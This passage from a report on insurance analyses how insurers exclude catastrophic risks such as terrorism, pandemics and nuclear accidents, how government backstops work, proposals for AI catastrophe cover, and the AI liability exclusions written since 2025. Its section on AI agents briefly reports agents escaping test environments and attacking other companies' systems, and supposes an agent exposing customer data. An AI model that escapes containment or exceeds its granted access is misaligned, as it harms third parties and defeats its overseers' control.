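| What the underwriter knew | Premium | Probability that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Probability and size of loss both known | $17,500 | 1.75% |
| Size of loss uncertain | $24,400 | 2.44% |
| Probability uncertain | $27,000 | 2.70% |
| Both uncertain | $32,300 | 3.23% |

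If the tank's owner will pay at most $25,000, the insurer can sell the policy while experts agree on the probability. Once the experts disagree, the insurer asks for $27,000 and the owner won't buy, although the best estimate of the risk has not changed.

A separate survey of actuaries, who calculate the prices that underwriters start from, found a much larger effect. Of the 1,165 people surveyed, 463 gave valid replies. The actuaries priced a warranty on 100,000 computer components, each with a 1 percent chance of needing a $100 repair, so the expected cost was $100,000. If the components failed independently, the median answers implied a premium of about $105,000 when the probability was known and $200,000 when it was ambiguous. If the components would either all fail or all work, the implied premiums were about $122,000 and $1.1 million.

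The case in which all the warranties fail together is also a cleaner test of ambiguity aversion. When failures are independent, an insurer has a sound reason to charge more for a doubtful probability, because one wrong estimate would affect every warranty. When they all fail together, there is only one large risk, and an insurer that cares only about the possible losses and their average probabilities should charge the same whether the probability is known or doubtful, but the actuaries charged nine times as much when it was doubtful.

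Six actuaries returned the questionnaire saying they would not insure the risk, and all six had received a version with an ambiguous probability. In interviews, reinsurance underwriters said they would probably offer cover at a higher price if experts disagreed or the risk was unfamiliar. They tended to decline at any price if they suspected that an important fact was missing or could not judge how good their information was.

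The evidence is limited. Only 14 to 22 actuaries answered each version of the warranty question, and the reinsurers' survey had a response rate of 9 percent. Respondents did not risk losing money or customers by naming a high price. The underwriters may also have been thinking about their companies' other policies, although they were told to consider only the new risk. Still, all three groups quoted higher prices when the risk was ambiguous, and the refusals resemble what insurers said about terrorism in 2001 and nanotubes in 2008.

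Ambiguity aversion can affect insurers' decisions about a risk only if they are trying to price it. The chance of a huge terrorist attack was at least as uncertain in August 2001 as in October, but in August no underwriter was quoting a price for it. This helps explain why insurers included terrorism cover at no extra charge one year and refused to sell it the next.

### Risks insurers had and had not considered

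Trout draws a related distinction between "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". Insurers recognise a known unknown but are unsure how likely or costly it is. Trout gives reactor accidents, extra deaths in a pandemic and large cyberattacks as examples, and concludes that insurers have priced them competently. Unknown unknowns are risks that insurers never considered, such as an attack on the scale of September 11 or the effect of long lockdowns on business interruption insurance. Trout adds that governments and other businesses were no better at foreseeing these losses.

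Life insurance supports the distinction, because life insurers model epidemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Few people had foreseen that the pandemic would also affect cyber insurance, where claims rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 as criminals exploited public anxiety and hurried moves to remote work.

Trout's evidence on large cyberattacks is weaker. In 2017, the year of NotPetya, American cyber insurers' claims came to only 32.4 percent of their premiums, which Trout takes as a sign that they had priced such attacks successfully. But about nine-tenths of the insured loss from NotPetya fell on other policies, mostly property policies whose insurers had not priced it at all. The attack surprised many property insurers, although cyber insurers already knew of the risk.

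Terrorism in London fits badly too. British insurers had known about IRA bombs for two decades and still charged nothing to cover them. American insurers had seen the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and Trout finds it curious that earlier attacks costing hundreds of millions of dollars produced so little reaction. In both countries insurers knew about the peril but underestimated how large a single loss could be.

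American property insurers had likewise considered pandemics before they adopted the 2006 virus exclusion. Trout writes that many insurers thought they had excluded pandemics until courts ruled against them. That describes some British insurers better than American ones, which won most of their cases.

The distinction therefore works better for particular kinds of loss than for whole perils. An insurer may recognise disease as a risk to life but not foresee that a government will close every restaurant in the country. Insurers that recognise a peril also may not keep covering it in ordinary policies. They recognised the risk of reactor accidents early and moved it into separate pools.

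### When the feared loss did not arrive

Insurance Journal's *Y2K Bug Had Less Impact Than Expected* (2000) reported that in February 2000 the rating agency Standard & Poor's found that insurers had received only a "nominal" number of year 2000 claims and notices. The agency was still concerned about the cost of repairs, which it estimated at $200 billion worldwide. Some companies argued that their insurers should reimburse what they had spent on repairs because they had spent it to prevent a larger loss.

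The largest such claims failed mostly for reasons other than the new exclusions. The telephone company GTE sought $381 million from its property insurers, but a federal court in New Jersey ruled in 2003 that older exclusions for design defects and inherent faults already barred the claim, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Insurers dodge $381M Y2K bullet* (2003). The anticipatory exclusions may therefore have removed less cover than policyholders feared, at least for repair costs.

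The year 2000 exclusion was also slow to disappear. Missouri's guidance on the exclusions lapsed in October 2000, but PropertyCasualty360's *Commercial General Liability Endorsements* (2008) still described a year 2000 endorsement in a list of forms. The list does not show how many insurers still used the endorsement. An obsolete exclusion costs an insurer almost nothing to keep, and few customers will bargain to remove it.

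Continental Western took its nanotechnology documents off its website the day they attracted press attention, but kept the exclusion at the time. In December 2008, Vorys told clients in *Nanotechnology Excluded from Insurance* that the exclusion had applied since November 15. Other insurers had not followed by 2009, according to a journal article quoted in Jim's *Insurance industry looking for more data on nanotechnology risks*. It is unclear whether Continental Western later withdrew the exclusion.

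Insurers kept the more important anticipatory exclusions, those for nuclear accidents and viruses, through many years without a large loss. A long period without one is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe will not happen, so it gives insurers little reason to restore cover.

Insurers have started to reverse some loss-driven exclusions, though slowly and with help. On August 24, 2026, Aviva made terrorism cover standard in several policies for small British businesses (Rosanes, *Aviva embeds terrorism cover in SME policies*). Such policies had generally excluded it for more than 30 years. Aviva used an incentive scheme from Pool Re, the reinsurer that the industry and government set up in 1993. Pool Re (2025) had estimated that only 4 percent of small and medium-sized businesses had terrorism cover. According to Aviva (2026), many of the others believed that their ordinary property insurance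 already included it.

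## Who carried the risk after private insurers excluded it

An exclusion removes a loss from the insurer's books but leaves open who pays instead. Insurers pooled the risk of reactor accidents and kept selling war cover for ships and aircraft in a separate market. Governments provided cover for war damage on land during the Second World War, and later for terrorism. Most businesses have no replacement for the pandemic cover they lost.

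| Peril | Who carries most of the excluded risk | The government's part |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor accident (United States) | A private pool, then all reactor owners together | Congress decides on any relief above that |
| War at sea and in the air | Specialist insurers | Its own schemes in a major war |
| War on land | Property owners | Schemes during the Second World War only |
| Terrorism | Ordinary insurers, up to a limit | Loans in Britain, direct payments in the United States |
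| State-backed cyberattack | The affected businesses, unless they buy separate cover | None, unless the attack counts as terrorism |
| Pandemic closures | The affected businesses | Relief decided after the event |

### War damage on land

When London insurers agreed in 1937 to stop covering war on land, the British government promised only to pay what compensation it could afford once a war was over. That was little help to someone whose shop had just burned down. After the Blitz began, Parliament passed the War Damage Act 1941, which also applied to earlier bombing in the same war.

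For land and buildings, the scheme worked more like a tax than insurance. Owners had to contribute 10 percent of their property's annual rental value each year for five years. The owner of a house worth £30 a year in rent paid £15 in total, whether it stood beside the London docks or in a Highland village. If bombs damaged the house, a new War Damage Commission paid for the repairs. If they destroyed it, the commission paid its value at March 1939 prices, often years later. The state paid the large part of the cost that contributions did not cover.

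The United States set up what became the War Damage Corporation within a week of the attack on Pearl Harbor. It covered property for free until July 1942 and then sold policies to anyone who wanted one. Private insurers issued the policies, handled the claims and took a 10 percent share of the profits or losses, up to a limit. Congress authorized up to $1 billion for the corporation. The corporation collected over $200 million in premiums and paid out very little because the mainland was almost untouched.

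The British scheme was compulsory, so owners in safe areas could not opt out and leave it insuring only the likely targets. The American scheme was voluntary but avoided this problem because there was so little bombing. Apart from paying old claims, neither scheme lasted much beyond the 1940s, and owners have since carried the risk of war damage on land themselves.

### Pool Re

Under the terrorism schemes, private insurers kept selling the policies. Pool Re, set up in Britain in 1993, is a mutual reinsurer whose members are insurers. Members must offer terrorism cover to commercial property customers who ask for it, and they pay Pool Re a premium to reinsure that cover.

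After an attack, the Treasury certifies whether it was an act of terrorism under the scheme. If Pool Re disagrees, a tribunal can decide. Each insurer pays its customers' claims up to a fixed amount, called its retention, and Pool Re covers the rest from a fund built up from premiums. If that fund runs out, the Treasury lends Pool Re the balance, without limit, and Pool Re repays the loan from later premiums. Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee, which it has never had to use.

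### The American formula

The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA) charges insurers nothing in advance. In return for the government's promise, they must offer terrorism cover to their commercial customers, who may decline it. After an attack the programme works as follows:

1. The Treasury secretary certifies the event, after consulting the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security. It must be a violent or dangerous act meant to coerce civilians or influence the government, and it must cause more than $5 million of insured losses.
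2. The government pays only if insured losses from certified acts in the year exceed $200 million, a trigger that Congressional Research Service (2026) notes was half as high before 2015.
3. Each insurer pays a deductible equal to 20 percent of the premiums it earned the year before on the types of commercial insurance in the programme. Above that, according to NAIC, it still pays 20 percent of its losses, and the government pays the other 80 percent.
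4. Once insured losses reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor an insurer that has met its deductible owes any more.
5. The Treasury recovers some or all of its money through a surcharge on commercial policies across the country, including those of customers who declined terrorism cover.

The amount the Treasury must recover depends on the industry retention, which is roughly the sum of all participating insurers' deductibles. The Treasury Department's *IMARA Calculation for Calendar Year 2026 Under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2025) sets the retention at about $58.7 billion, or at the year's total insured loss if that is lower. If insurers' own payments are less than the retention, the Treasury must collect 140 percent of the difference.

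Suppose a certified attack causes $50 billion of insured losses. If the losses fell on every insurer in proportion to its premiums, each insurer's loss would equal about 85 percent of its deductible, and the government would pay nothing. A real attack would probably hit some insurers much harder than others. The middle column below assumes that the affected insurers' deductibles total $20 billion and that each insurer's losses exceed its deductible. The last column shows a loss at the cap, with deductibles totaling $40 billion.

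| | $50 billion, spread evenly | $50 billion, concentrated | $100 billion, concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurers' deductibles | $50 billion (not fully used) | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Insurers' 20 percent share above that | None | $6 billion | $12 billion |
| Government payment | None | $24 billion | $48 billion |
| Compulsory surcharge on policyholders | None | $33.6 billion | About $9.3 billion |

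In the $50 billion case, the government is in effect making a loan, which other policyholders repay along with a large extra amount. Taxpayers carry much more of the risk in the $100 billion case, where the Treasury may recover more than the $9.3 billion but is not required to.

The federal terrorism insurance programme has never had to pay. *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that no certified event has ever triggered it. The Treasury did not certify even the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

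Congress meant TRIA to last three years but has extended it four times, and it now expires on December 31, 2027. The House voted 373 to 15 on June 29, 2026, to extend it to the end of 2034, and the Senate passed its own bill with the same end date by unanimous consent on September 28. According to *Reauthorizing Federal Terrorism Insurance* (2026), a page from the Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry lobby group, the Senate bill would keep the programme's structure, while the House bill would raise the certification threshold from $5 million to $10 million from 2029. In late November the two chambers still had to agree on one version.

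Congress let the act expire for 12 days after the end of 2014. *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation* (2026), from Senator Crapo's office, states that exclusions insurers had already filed with regulators then took effect automatically, making terrorism cover "effectively unavailable". Crapo was arguing for an extension, and policies without such an exclusion would have kept their cover. Still, these conditional exclusions let insurers withdraw cover without waiting for the next renewal, whereas in 2001 they waited.

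### Two plans for pandemics

In May 2020 Representative Carolyn Maloney introduced the Pandemic Risk Insurance Act, which applied TRIA's design to future pandemics. Insurers could choose whether to join. Once the government declared a public health emergency and losses passed $250 million, a participating insurer would pay a deductible of 5 percent of its premiums. The government would pay 95 percent of losses above the deductible, up to a total of $750 billion.

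Even these terms left insurers with a good deal of risk. An insurer with $1 billion in relevant annual premiums and $10 billion in pandemic claims would pay a $50 million deductible and 5 percent of the remaining $9.95 billion, or about $548 million in total. It would lose more than half of those premiums while the pandemic was also hurting its other business and its investments.

The insurers' trade associations proposed the Business Continuity Protection Program. A business would buy protection from the federal government, through an insurer or agent, at least 90 days before an emergency. If the president declared a viral emergency, the business would automatically receive up to 80 percent of its payroll and other operating costs for three months. Insurers would help sell the program but carry none of the risk.

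Neither plan became law, and Maloney's bill never left committee. Groups representing policyholders wanted insurers to risk some of their own money, but insurers refused because they considered the risk uninsurable. Both plans also covered only future pandemics, which probably made them seem much less urgent while Congress was spending heavily on the one already under way.

The United States lent businesses about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program and forgave most of the loans. Britain spent about £70 billion on the wages of furloughed workers. These programmes started within weeks and required no proof of physical damage. But they were imprecise. Early on, an American business could qualify by certifying that economic uncertainty made the loan necessary, even if it later lost little or no income.

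Britain did create a backstop for one industry, film and television. Insurers had stopped selling cover for COVID-19 disruption, and investors would not finance a production without it. In July 2020 the government announced a £500 million scheme, which opened to applications that October. Producers paid a fee to join, and the scheme compensated them if COVID-19 delayed or stopped filming.

### Which perils gained a backstop

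In peacetime, governments were more likely to take on an excluded risk if customers could not do business without insurance. Reactor operators needed it for a licence. Property developers needed it for a loan, and *Terrorism Risk Insurance* (Webel, 2022) describes the fear in 2001 that cancelled property deals would lead to job losses in other industries. An RER survey found that a lack of terrorism cover had stalled or cancelled more than $15 billion of transactions in the 14 months before TRIA. RER was seeking the law's renewal, and the figure includes deals that were only delayed, but it fits the accounts Hillman collected at the time. Restaurants, by contrast, did not need pandemic cover to open or borrow, so losing it did not stop them from trading.

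A concentrated industry also made a scheme easier to organise. Congress could make reactor owners share each other's losses because there were so few of them. Terrorism could affect many kinds of business, but large property owners, lenders and insurers had a strong common interest in a backstop, and in 2002 RER helped form a coalition of commercial customers to press for one. The businesses that closed in 2020 ranged from hairdressers to airlines, and their insurers opposed the bill that most resembled TRIA.

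The size of the loss also mattered. An insurers' association estimated in spring 2020 that closures were costing small American businesses $255 billion to $431 billion a month, so a single month might cost at least five times the insured losses from September 11. The government still found the money, but private insurers could pay only a small part of a loss that large. Running a scheme through them therefore had little advantage for the government over paying businesses directly.

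The wartime schemes do not fit this pattern. Their potential losses were enormous and property owners were spread across the country, but both governments needed to keep factories running and workers housed. The peacetime pattern is drawn from only a few cases, and a determined government could depart from it.

Who will carry the risk of cyberattacks is still undecided. TRIA can cover an attack that the Treasury certifies as terrorism, but Hermann (2026), in *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*, questions whether a programme designed for physical attacks could serve as a backstop for catastrophic cyberterrorism. FDD (2026), a Washington national security think tank, has asked the Treasury to recommend a separate cyber reinsurance programme with its own trigger, a cap on total payments and a way to recover public money.

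### Whether a backstop weakens care

If the government pays for the worst losses, insurers have less reason to check how well their customers prevent them, and customers have less reason to spend money on safety. Economists call this moral hazard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a report on AI insurance, calls the terrorism programme "a straight subsidy" and cites evidence that it has created moral hazard, but praises the Price-Anderson Act for making the nuclear industry pay before the government does.

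After a $50 billion attack, policyholders would repay more than the government had spent, so "straight subsidy" is too strong a term. The term is fairer for a very large attack. In either case, the surcharge does not reward care, because a company that protected its building well pays the same rate as one that did not.

Price-Anderson has a similar weakness. The government's old indemnity fee for a reactor depended only on its maximum power, so an owner could not lower it by running the plant more safely (Trout, 2024, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*).

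Trout answers the general objection by arguing that governments already act as insurers of last resort. No government can credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help, so companies can expect some rescue even if no law provides for it. An explicit scheme lets the government charge for that protection and demand safety measures in return. This is a good reason to prefer a priced backstop to an unspoken one, but it does not justify a free one. In his later paper on regulation by insurance, Trout warns that a badly designed backstop would create "severe moral hazard".

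The objection is also stronger for AI than for terrorism, because an AI developer decides what to build, how to test it and when to release it. A landlord can install barriers but has little influence over whether terrorists attack.

### A layered backstop for AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to prepare a federal backstop for AI modeled on the Price-Anderson Act. Under the plan in its paper *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), losses would be paid first by private insurance and the companies' own money, then by a fund supplied by the AI industry, and then by the government.

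Congress would have to define three parts of the trigger in advance: a category of failure in a foundation model (a general model that many other companies build on), a minimum total loss, and an official who certifies the event. CSIS cites the Merck litigation as a warning that unclear wording could be expensive. It also wants the government to collect data on AI incidents before setting the terms, because without that data nobody would know how large each layer should be.

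CSIS mentions roughly $500 million for the private layer and tens of billions of dollars for the industry layer. It attributes both amounts to an industry report whose 37 authors include staff of insurers and of the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI. The amounts are close to the figures *Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives for nuclear power, about $500 million and $13 billion, so they are better read as an analogy than as an estimate of AI losses.

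*Underwriting the Agent Economy* adds some detail on how the layers might work. Leading AI companies could own a mutual insurer that covered them all, which would give each a financial reason to watch the others. The government could help set prices by sharing summary scores from classified model tests that no private insurer could run.

American insurers had already committed $60 million per reactor before the Price-Anderson Act passed, and no government took on the general risk of pandemic closures. CSIS is therefore partly wrong to suggest that private insurers agreed to cover nuclear, terrorism and pandemic risks only once governments had taken on the worst losses. A promise of public money can also make companies less careful, even if nobody ever claims it. CSIS overlooks this moral hazard when it argues that a government backstop would never pay out, and so would cost nothing, if private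 insurers turn out to cope with AI.

### A government insurer of last resort

Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes a federal programme for disasters too large for any private insurer to cover, including human extinction. Any developer that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. In return, the government would cover the developer's liability for such a disaster.

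The fee would depend on how likely a disaster was and how much harm it would do. If a run had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, for example, a fee equal to the expected loss would be $100 million. A government agency would estimate the harm, and the probability would come from a regular survey of experts, including the developers.

Developers would have an obvious reason to name low probabilities, so Trout would leave each developer's answers out of the calculation of its own fee and make sure that independent experts greatly outnumbered developers. The survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method in which respondents also predict what others will answer. Respondents earn money if their own answer proves more common than the group predicted. For example, if respondents expect 5 percent of the group to name a high risk and 15 percent do, those who named it earn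 a reward. In theory, people who expect most others to be honest do best by being honest themselves.

The fees would help pay for safety research, and projects with many separate backers would get the most public money. Trout accepts that this way of allocating funds and the survey method both need more testing. For the worst disasters, the programme would be a tax rather than insurance because, as Trout notes, the government could not pay for an existential catastrophe either.

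### Compulsory private insurance

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, has urged governments to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* works out a version of this idea for risks that private insurers could still bear.

In that plan, the trigger is a "Critical AI Occurrence", an event that causes catastrophic losses or easily could have. Trout suggests the definition might depend on the size of the loss, the technical failure involved, the type of threat or what was harmed. The developer alone would be liable up to a cap, without proof of fault, and would have to insure that liability.

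One argument for requiring AI companies to buy insurance is that those most willing to push ahead may be those that most underestimate the danger. A premium makes them pay now for a distant and uncertain cost. Trout also expects insurers to pool their capacity, as they did for reactors, and, because they would not be competing on price, to inspect developers and fund safety research.

The proposals differ mainly in what sets them off and who pays:

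| Proposal | Trigger | Who pays first | Who pays above that |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS's layered backstop | A certified foundation-model failure above a set total loss | Private insurers and the companies they cover | The AI industry, then the government |
| Trout's government programme | A fee for each large training run; cover for disasters too large to insure privately | The government, funded by developers' fees | The government |
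| Trout's compulsory insurance | A "Critical AI Occurrence" | The developer's insurers | Nobody above the liability cap, unless the government adds a layer |

If cover were compulsory, insurers might not be willing to sell enough of it. CSIS reports that specialist AI policies offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer, and that OpenAI has been able to buy only about $300 million of insurance in total. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level above which raising a liability cap would probably not make developers more careful. OpenAI's reported cover is 0.15 percent of that. In 1957 Congress avoided this problem by requiring operators of large reactors to carry only as much cover as private insurers would sell. If it did the same for AI today, almost all of a catastrophic loss would fall on the layers above private insurance.

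## AI exclusions written since 2025

American insurers began writing exclusions for artificial intelligence into liability policies in 2025. Many use optional forms that ISO made available in January 2026, and a few have drafted broader wording of their own. State regulators have approved many of these exclusions, but nobody appears to have published a count of the policies that carry one. Other insurers, particularly in Britain, have instead started to cover AI explicitly.

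### ISO's three endorsements

A commercial general liability policy has two main parts. Coverage A pays when the policyholder is liable for bodily injury or property damage. Coverage B pays for "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel, slander and copyright infringement in advertisements. A business can also buy separate cover for harm that its products cause after sale or that its work causes after completion.

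ISO's three endorsements each remove a different part of this cover:

| Form | Cover it changes | What it excludes when the harm arises out of generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability, Coverages A and B | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability, Coverage B only | Personal and advertising injury |
| CG 35 08 | Separate products and completed operations cover | Bodily injury and property damage |

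PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the forms, which are very short. CG 40 47 uses the phrase "arising out of" to link generative AI to each kind of harm it excludes. All three forms define generative AI as a "machine-based learning system or model that is trained on data" and that has "the ability to create content or responses", such as text, images, audio, video and code. Verisk based the definition on those from government sources and the NAIC, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, a page from Big “I”, an insurance agents' trade association.

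A chatbot or an image generator clearly fits this definition. A model that only labels photographs or scores loan applications fits less clearly, because the insurer would have to argue that a label or a score is a "response". The faulty factory vision system in Lyons' example might therefore fall outside the exclusion.

The forms do not specify who must have used the AI, so an insurer could rely on the exclusion even if a supplier's software produced the error. They also set no minimum for how much AI must have contributed to a loss, though they lack the full anti-concurrent causation wording found in many property policies. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) quotes a researcher who warns that a contractor might use AI for a single estimate or design decision and lose cover for a later claim. Gallagher's *What construction companies should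 know* gives the example of an error in an AI-assisted drawing that contributes to a structural failure. The insurer might refuse to pay even if the contractor's staff had reviewed and approved the drawing.

### Berkley's "absolute" exclusion

The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote a much longer exclusion for three other kinds of liability policy: directors and officers, which covers claims against a company's leaders; errors and omissions, which covers faulty professional work; and fiduciary, which covers mismanagement of employee benefit plans. National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions* reproduces the exclusion.

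Berkley's exclusion applies to claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence", whether by the policyholder or by anyone else. Its examples include promises made by a chatbot, inadequate staff training on AI, and failure to notice that someone else's content came from AI. Separate paragraphs exclude claims over what a company has told investors about AI, breaches of AI laws, and demands that the company investigate or respond to AI risks.

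Berkley also defines AI more broadly than ISO does. Its definition, which closely follows the OECD's, includes any machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", and the outputs can be predictions, recommendations or decisions as well as content. That would include a bank's credit-scoring model and probably an email spam filter. Many companies were using such systems long before chatbots became popular.

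CSIS points out that the word "alleged" lets an insurer invoke the exclusion whenever a plaintiff asserts, however weakly, that AI was involved.

Berkley's exclusion could apply even to a company that has never used AI itself. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a 2024 fraud in which criminals used deepfakes to impersonate executives of the engineering firm Arup on video calls and persuaded an employee to transfer about $25 million. If the same thing happened to a company with Berkley's exclusion in its directors and officers policy, and shareholders sued the directors for lax controls, the insurer could refuse the claim.

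Other insurers' exclusions fall between these two. Hamilton's wording applies to claims "in any way involving" the use of generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, and names ChatGPT, Bard, Midjourney and DALL-E as examples. Haynes Boone quotes similar wording from an actual policy, but that exclusion applies only to use "by the 'insured'", so it would not apply if someone else's deepfake harmed the policyholder.

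### AI agents

An AI agent carries out tasks, such as moving money or changing software, with little human supervision. ISO's three forms do not mention agents, but most agents run on language models and so fit the definition of generative AI. Some insurers have filed definitions that explicitly name autonomous agents, according to Big "I"'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*.

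AI agents can also cause losses that cyber insurance may not cover. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies' systems. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) explains that most cyber policies require a security event, such as unauthorised access. If a company gives an agent access to its network to fix weaknesses, and the agent exploits one and exposes customers' data, the company suffers a loss even though there was no hacker and perhaps no unauthorised access.

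Cyber insurers are mostly clarifying how their existing wording applies to AI. A Verisk executive told Claims Journal that some insurers were discussing two narrower exclusions. One would apply when a single AI model or platform contributes to losses at many organisations at once. The other would apply when an AI agent works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may classify as a non-cyber event.

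### Filing, approval and use

An insurer with an approved AI exclusion can choose which customers' policies carry it, or not use it at all, as with the terrorism form in 2002. Big “I” calls a filed form a "back-pocket tool".

CSIS reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026. Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, searched state filings for generative AI exclusions and found 4,078 records up to July 31, 2026, compared with none in mid-2025 (Rosanes). The records came from 49 states and the District of Columbia. A form filed in all 50 jurisdictions would produce 50 records, so the total is equivalent to about 82 forms filed in every one.

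The data firm Insuraviews found that seven large insurers made over 60 percent of the AI exclusion filings from January 1 to April 21, 2026. About 40 percent of the exclusions were for umbrella and excess policies, which pay after a customer's main liability policy reaches its limit.

State regulators have put up little resistance to AI exclusions, although reported approval rates differ widely. The news site The Information reported in April 2026 that regulators had approved more than 80 percent of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. Insuraviews found that regulators had approved just over 41 percent of filings and refused less than 1 percent. The rest may still have been under review, or filed in states where a form takes effect unless the regulator objects. Reasons for refusal included overly broad wording, missing definitions of generative AI and conflicts with new state AI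 laws.

There is much less evidence that insurers are using these exclusions. Of the 4,078 records, 2,369 were already in force, meaning that insurers could use those forms. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) relies on the same 2,369 records, so its headline describes filings as policies. AIG filed an exclusion but said it had no current plans to apply it. In an interview published in July, Joe Lam, who helped write ISO's forms, did not know how many insurers were adopting them (Carrier Management, 2026).

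Some insurers have started writing AI exclusions. Haynes Boone's example came from a real policy, and the broker Gallagher has seen exclusions appear in general liability policies. In November 2026, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described them as spreading through general liability and errors and omissions policies.

Predictions that nearly all insurers will use the exclusions deserve caution. Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* predicts rapid adoption because ISO forms underlie about 82 percent of American property and casualty policies, but the exclusion is an optional endorsement, and insurers can use ISO's main form without it. A co-founder of Testudo predicted before the forms took effect that 95 percent of insurers would adopt them immediately, but Testudo sells AI insurance and benefits if businesses believe they have lost their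 cover.

Darryl Smith of the law firm Clyde & Co said in *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* that the 2026 renewals would give the first real indication of how widely insurers meant to use the AI exclusions. If policies renew yearly, an insurer that received approval in the summer of 2026 will need until the summer of 2027 to add the exclusions to all its customers' policies.

### What the exclusions are for

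Insurers wrote these exclusions mainly in response to everyday lawsuits. A Gallagher study based on Testudo's data found that AI-related lawsuits in the United States rose 978 percent from 2021 to 2025, according to Carrier Management. Patent claims made up 11.9 percent of cases, copyright claims 11.2 percent, and claims over privacy and misuse of personal data 10.2 percent. Other common suits alleged discrimination or misleading statements to shareholders.

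The cost of liability cases over AI varies widely. A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer C$812 because its chatbot had given wrong information, while Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. CSIS argues that insurers can only guess at a premium when the average loss is so unstable.

Underwriters also collected little data on how their customers use AI, according to the report on a mid-2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants. Without that data, an insurer cannot easily charge careful customers less, which makes a blanket exclusion more attractive.

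Neither ISO's forms nor Berkley's exclusion refers to catastrophe or sets a minimum loss or number of victims. In most cases, ISO's 2002 terrorism exclusion applied only above set thresholds, but CG 40 47 applies to a $5,000 claim over an inaccurate advertisement as well as to a disaster.

Accumulation has still influenced insurers' thinking. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could not afford an AI provider's mistake that turned into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. But whether an exclusion written only for that concern applied would depend on how many customers one failure affected. Some cyber insurers are discussing this idea.

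CSIS may overstate how much cover the new exclusions have removed. To show that insurers are retreating, it cites a table from the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of corporate policy. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are marked "Excluded". But the Geneva Association published the table in October 2025, before ISO's forms took effect, and many of the gaps are much older than generative AI. For example, ordinary policies generally did not cover patent infringement, whether or not AI was involved. In the same table, general liability and product liability policies still covered injury and property damage from AI defects, the cover that CG 40 47 removes.

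### A fire started by an AI system

The ISO and Berkley exclusions do not change property, life or workers' compensation policies, most of which still do not mention AI. About 97 percent of the records Trades Coverage found concerned general liability, umbrella, errors and omissions, or two kinds of business package policy. Package policies also include property cover, so some exclusions may apply to property.

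Suppose a bakery uses an AI agent built on a language model to run its ovens overnight. The agent sets the temperature too high and starts a fire. The fire causes $3 million of damage to the bakery and $800,000 to the shop next door, and burns a bakery employee. The bakery's general liability policy carries CG 40 47, but its other policies do not mention AI.

- **The bakery building:** The property insurer should pay the $3 million, less the deductible, because the policy covers fire.
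- **The employee:** Workers' compensation should pay for medical care and part of the lost wages.
- **The shop next door:** The shop's own property insurer should pay its owner, and can then try to recover the $800,000 from the bakery. The bakery's liability insurer could refuse to help, because the damage arose out of generative AI.

If the bakery's policy had carried CG 40 48 instead, the liability insurer would still have to pay, because that form excludes only personal and advertising injury.

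The bakery could try to recover the money from the AI model's supplier, but it might not get much. CSIS notes that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, so a bakery that paid $2,400 a year could recover at most $2,400.

The state fire and workers' compensation laws that limited the terrorism exclusions of 2002 would also make some of this silent cover hard to remove.

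Jones Day (2026) suggests that cyber or property insurance might cover lost income when an AI logistics platform fails. If the failure damages nothing physical, the cyber policy seems more likely to cover the loss, because most property policies require physical loss or damage, as many businesses discovered during the pandemic.

### Insurers that promise AI cover

Some British insurers are adding wording that explicitly covers AI to their main commercial policies, while American insurers still focus on exclusions, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* in October 2026. The specialist insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June. Beazley told Claims Journal that companies wanted broad cyber policies to include AI risks and that it was developing new coverage. Its underwriters ask customers how they manage AI and make the answers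 a condition of cover.

QBE's cyber policies also continue to pay when an AI-related event leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Its head of cyber describes AI as a "risk amplifier" rather than a fundamentally new risk.

Specialist policies cover some losses that ordinary ones may exclude. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Testudo designed its policy to cover injury, property damage, defamation, copyright infringement and financial loss caused by AI outputs. Testudo planned to sell mainly to companies that use other firms' AI, and to turn away companies that develop generative AI or customise general models, which are the ones best placed to prevent a serious failure in the model itself.

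These policies also have low limits, at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The American solar company Wolf River Electric is suing Google over false statements in Google's AI search summaries and seeks at least $110 million, more than twice the largest of these limits.

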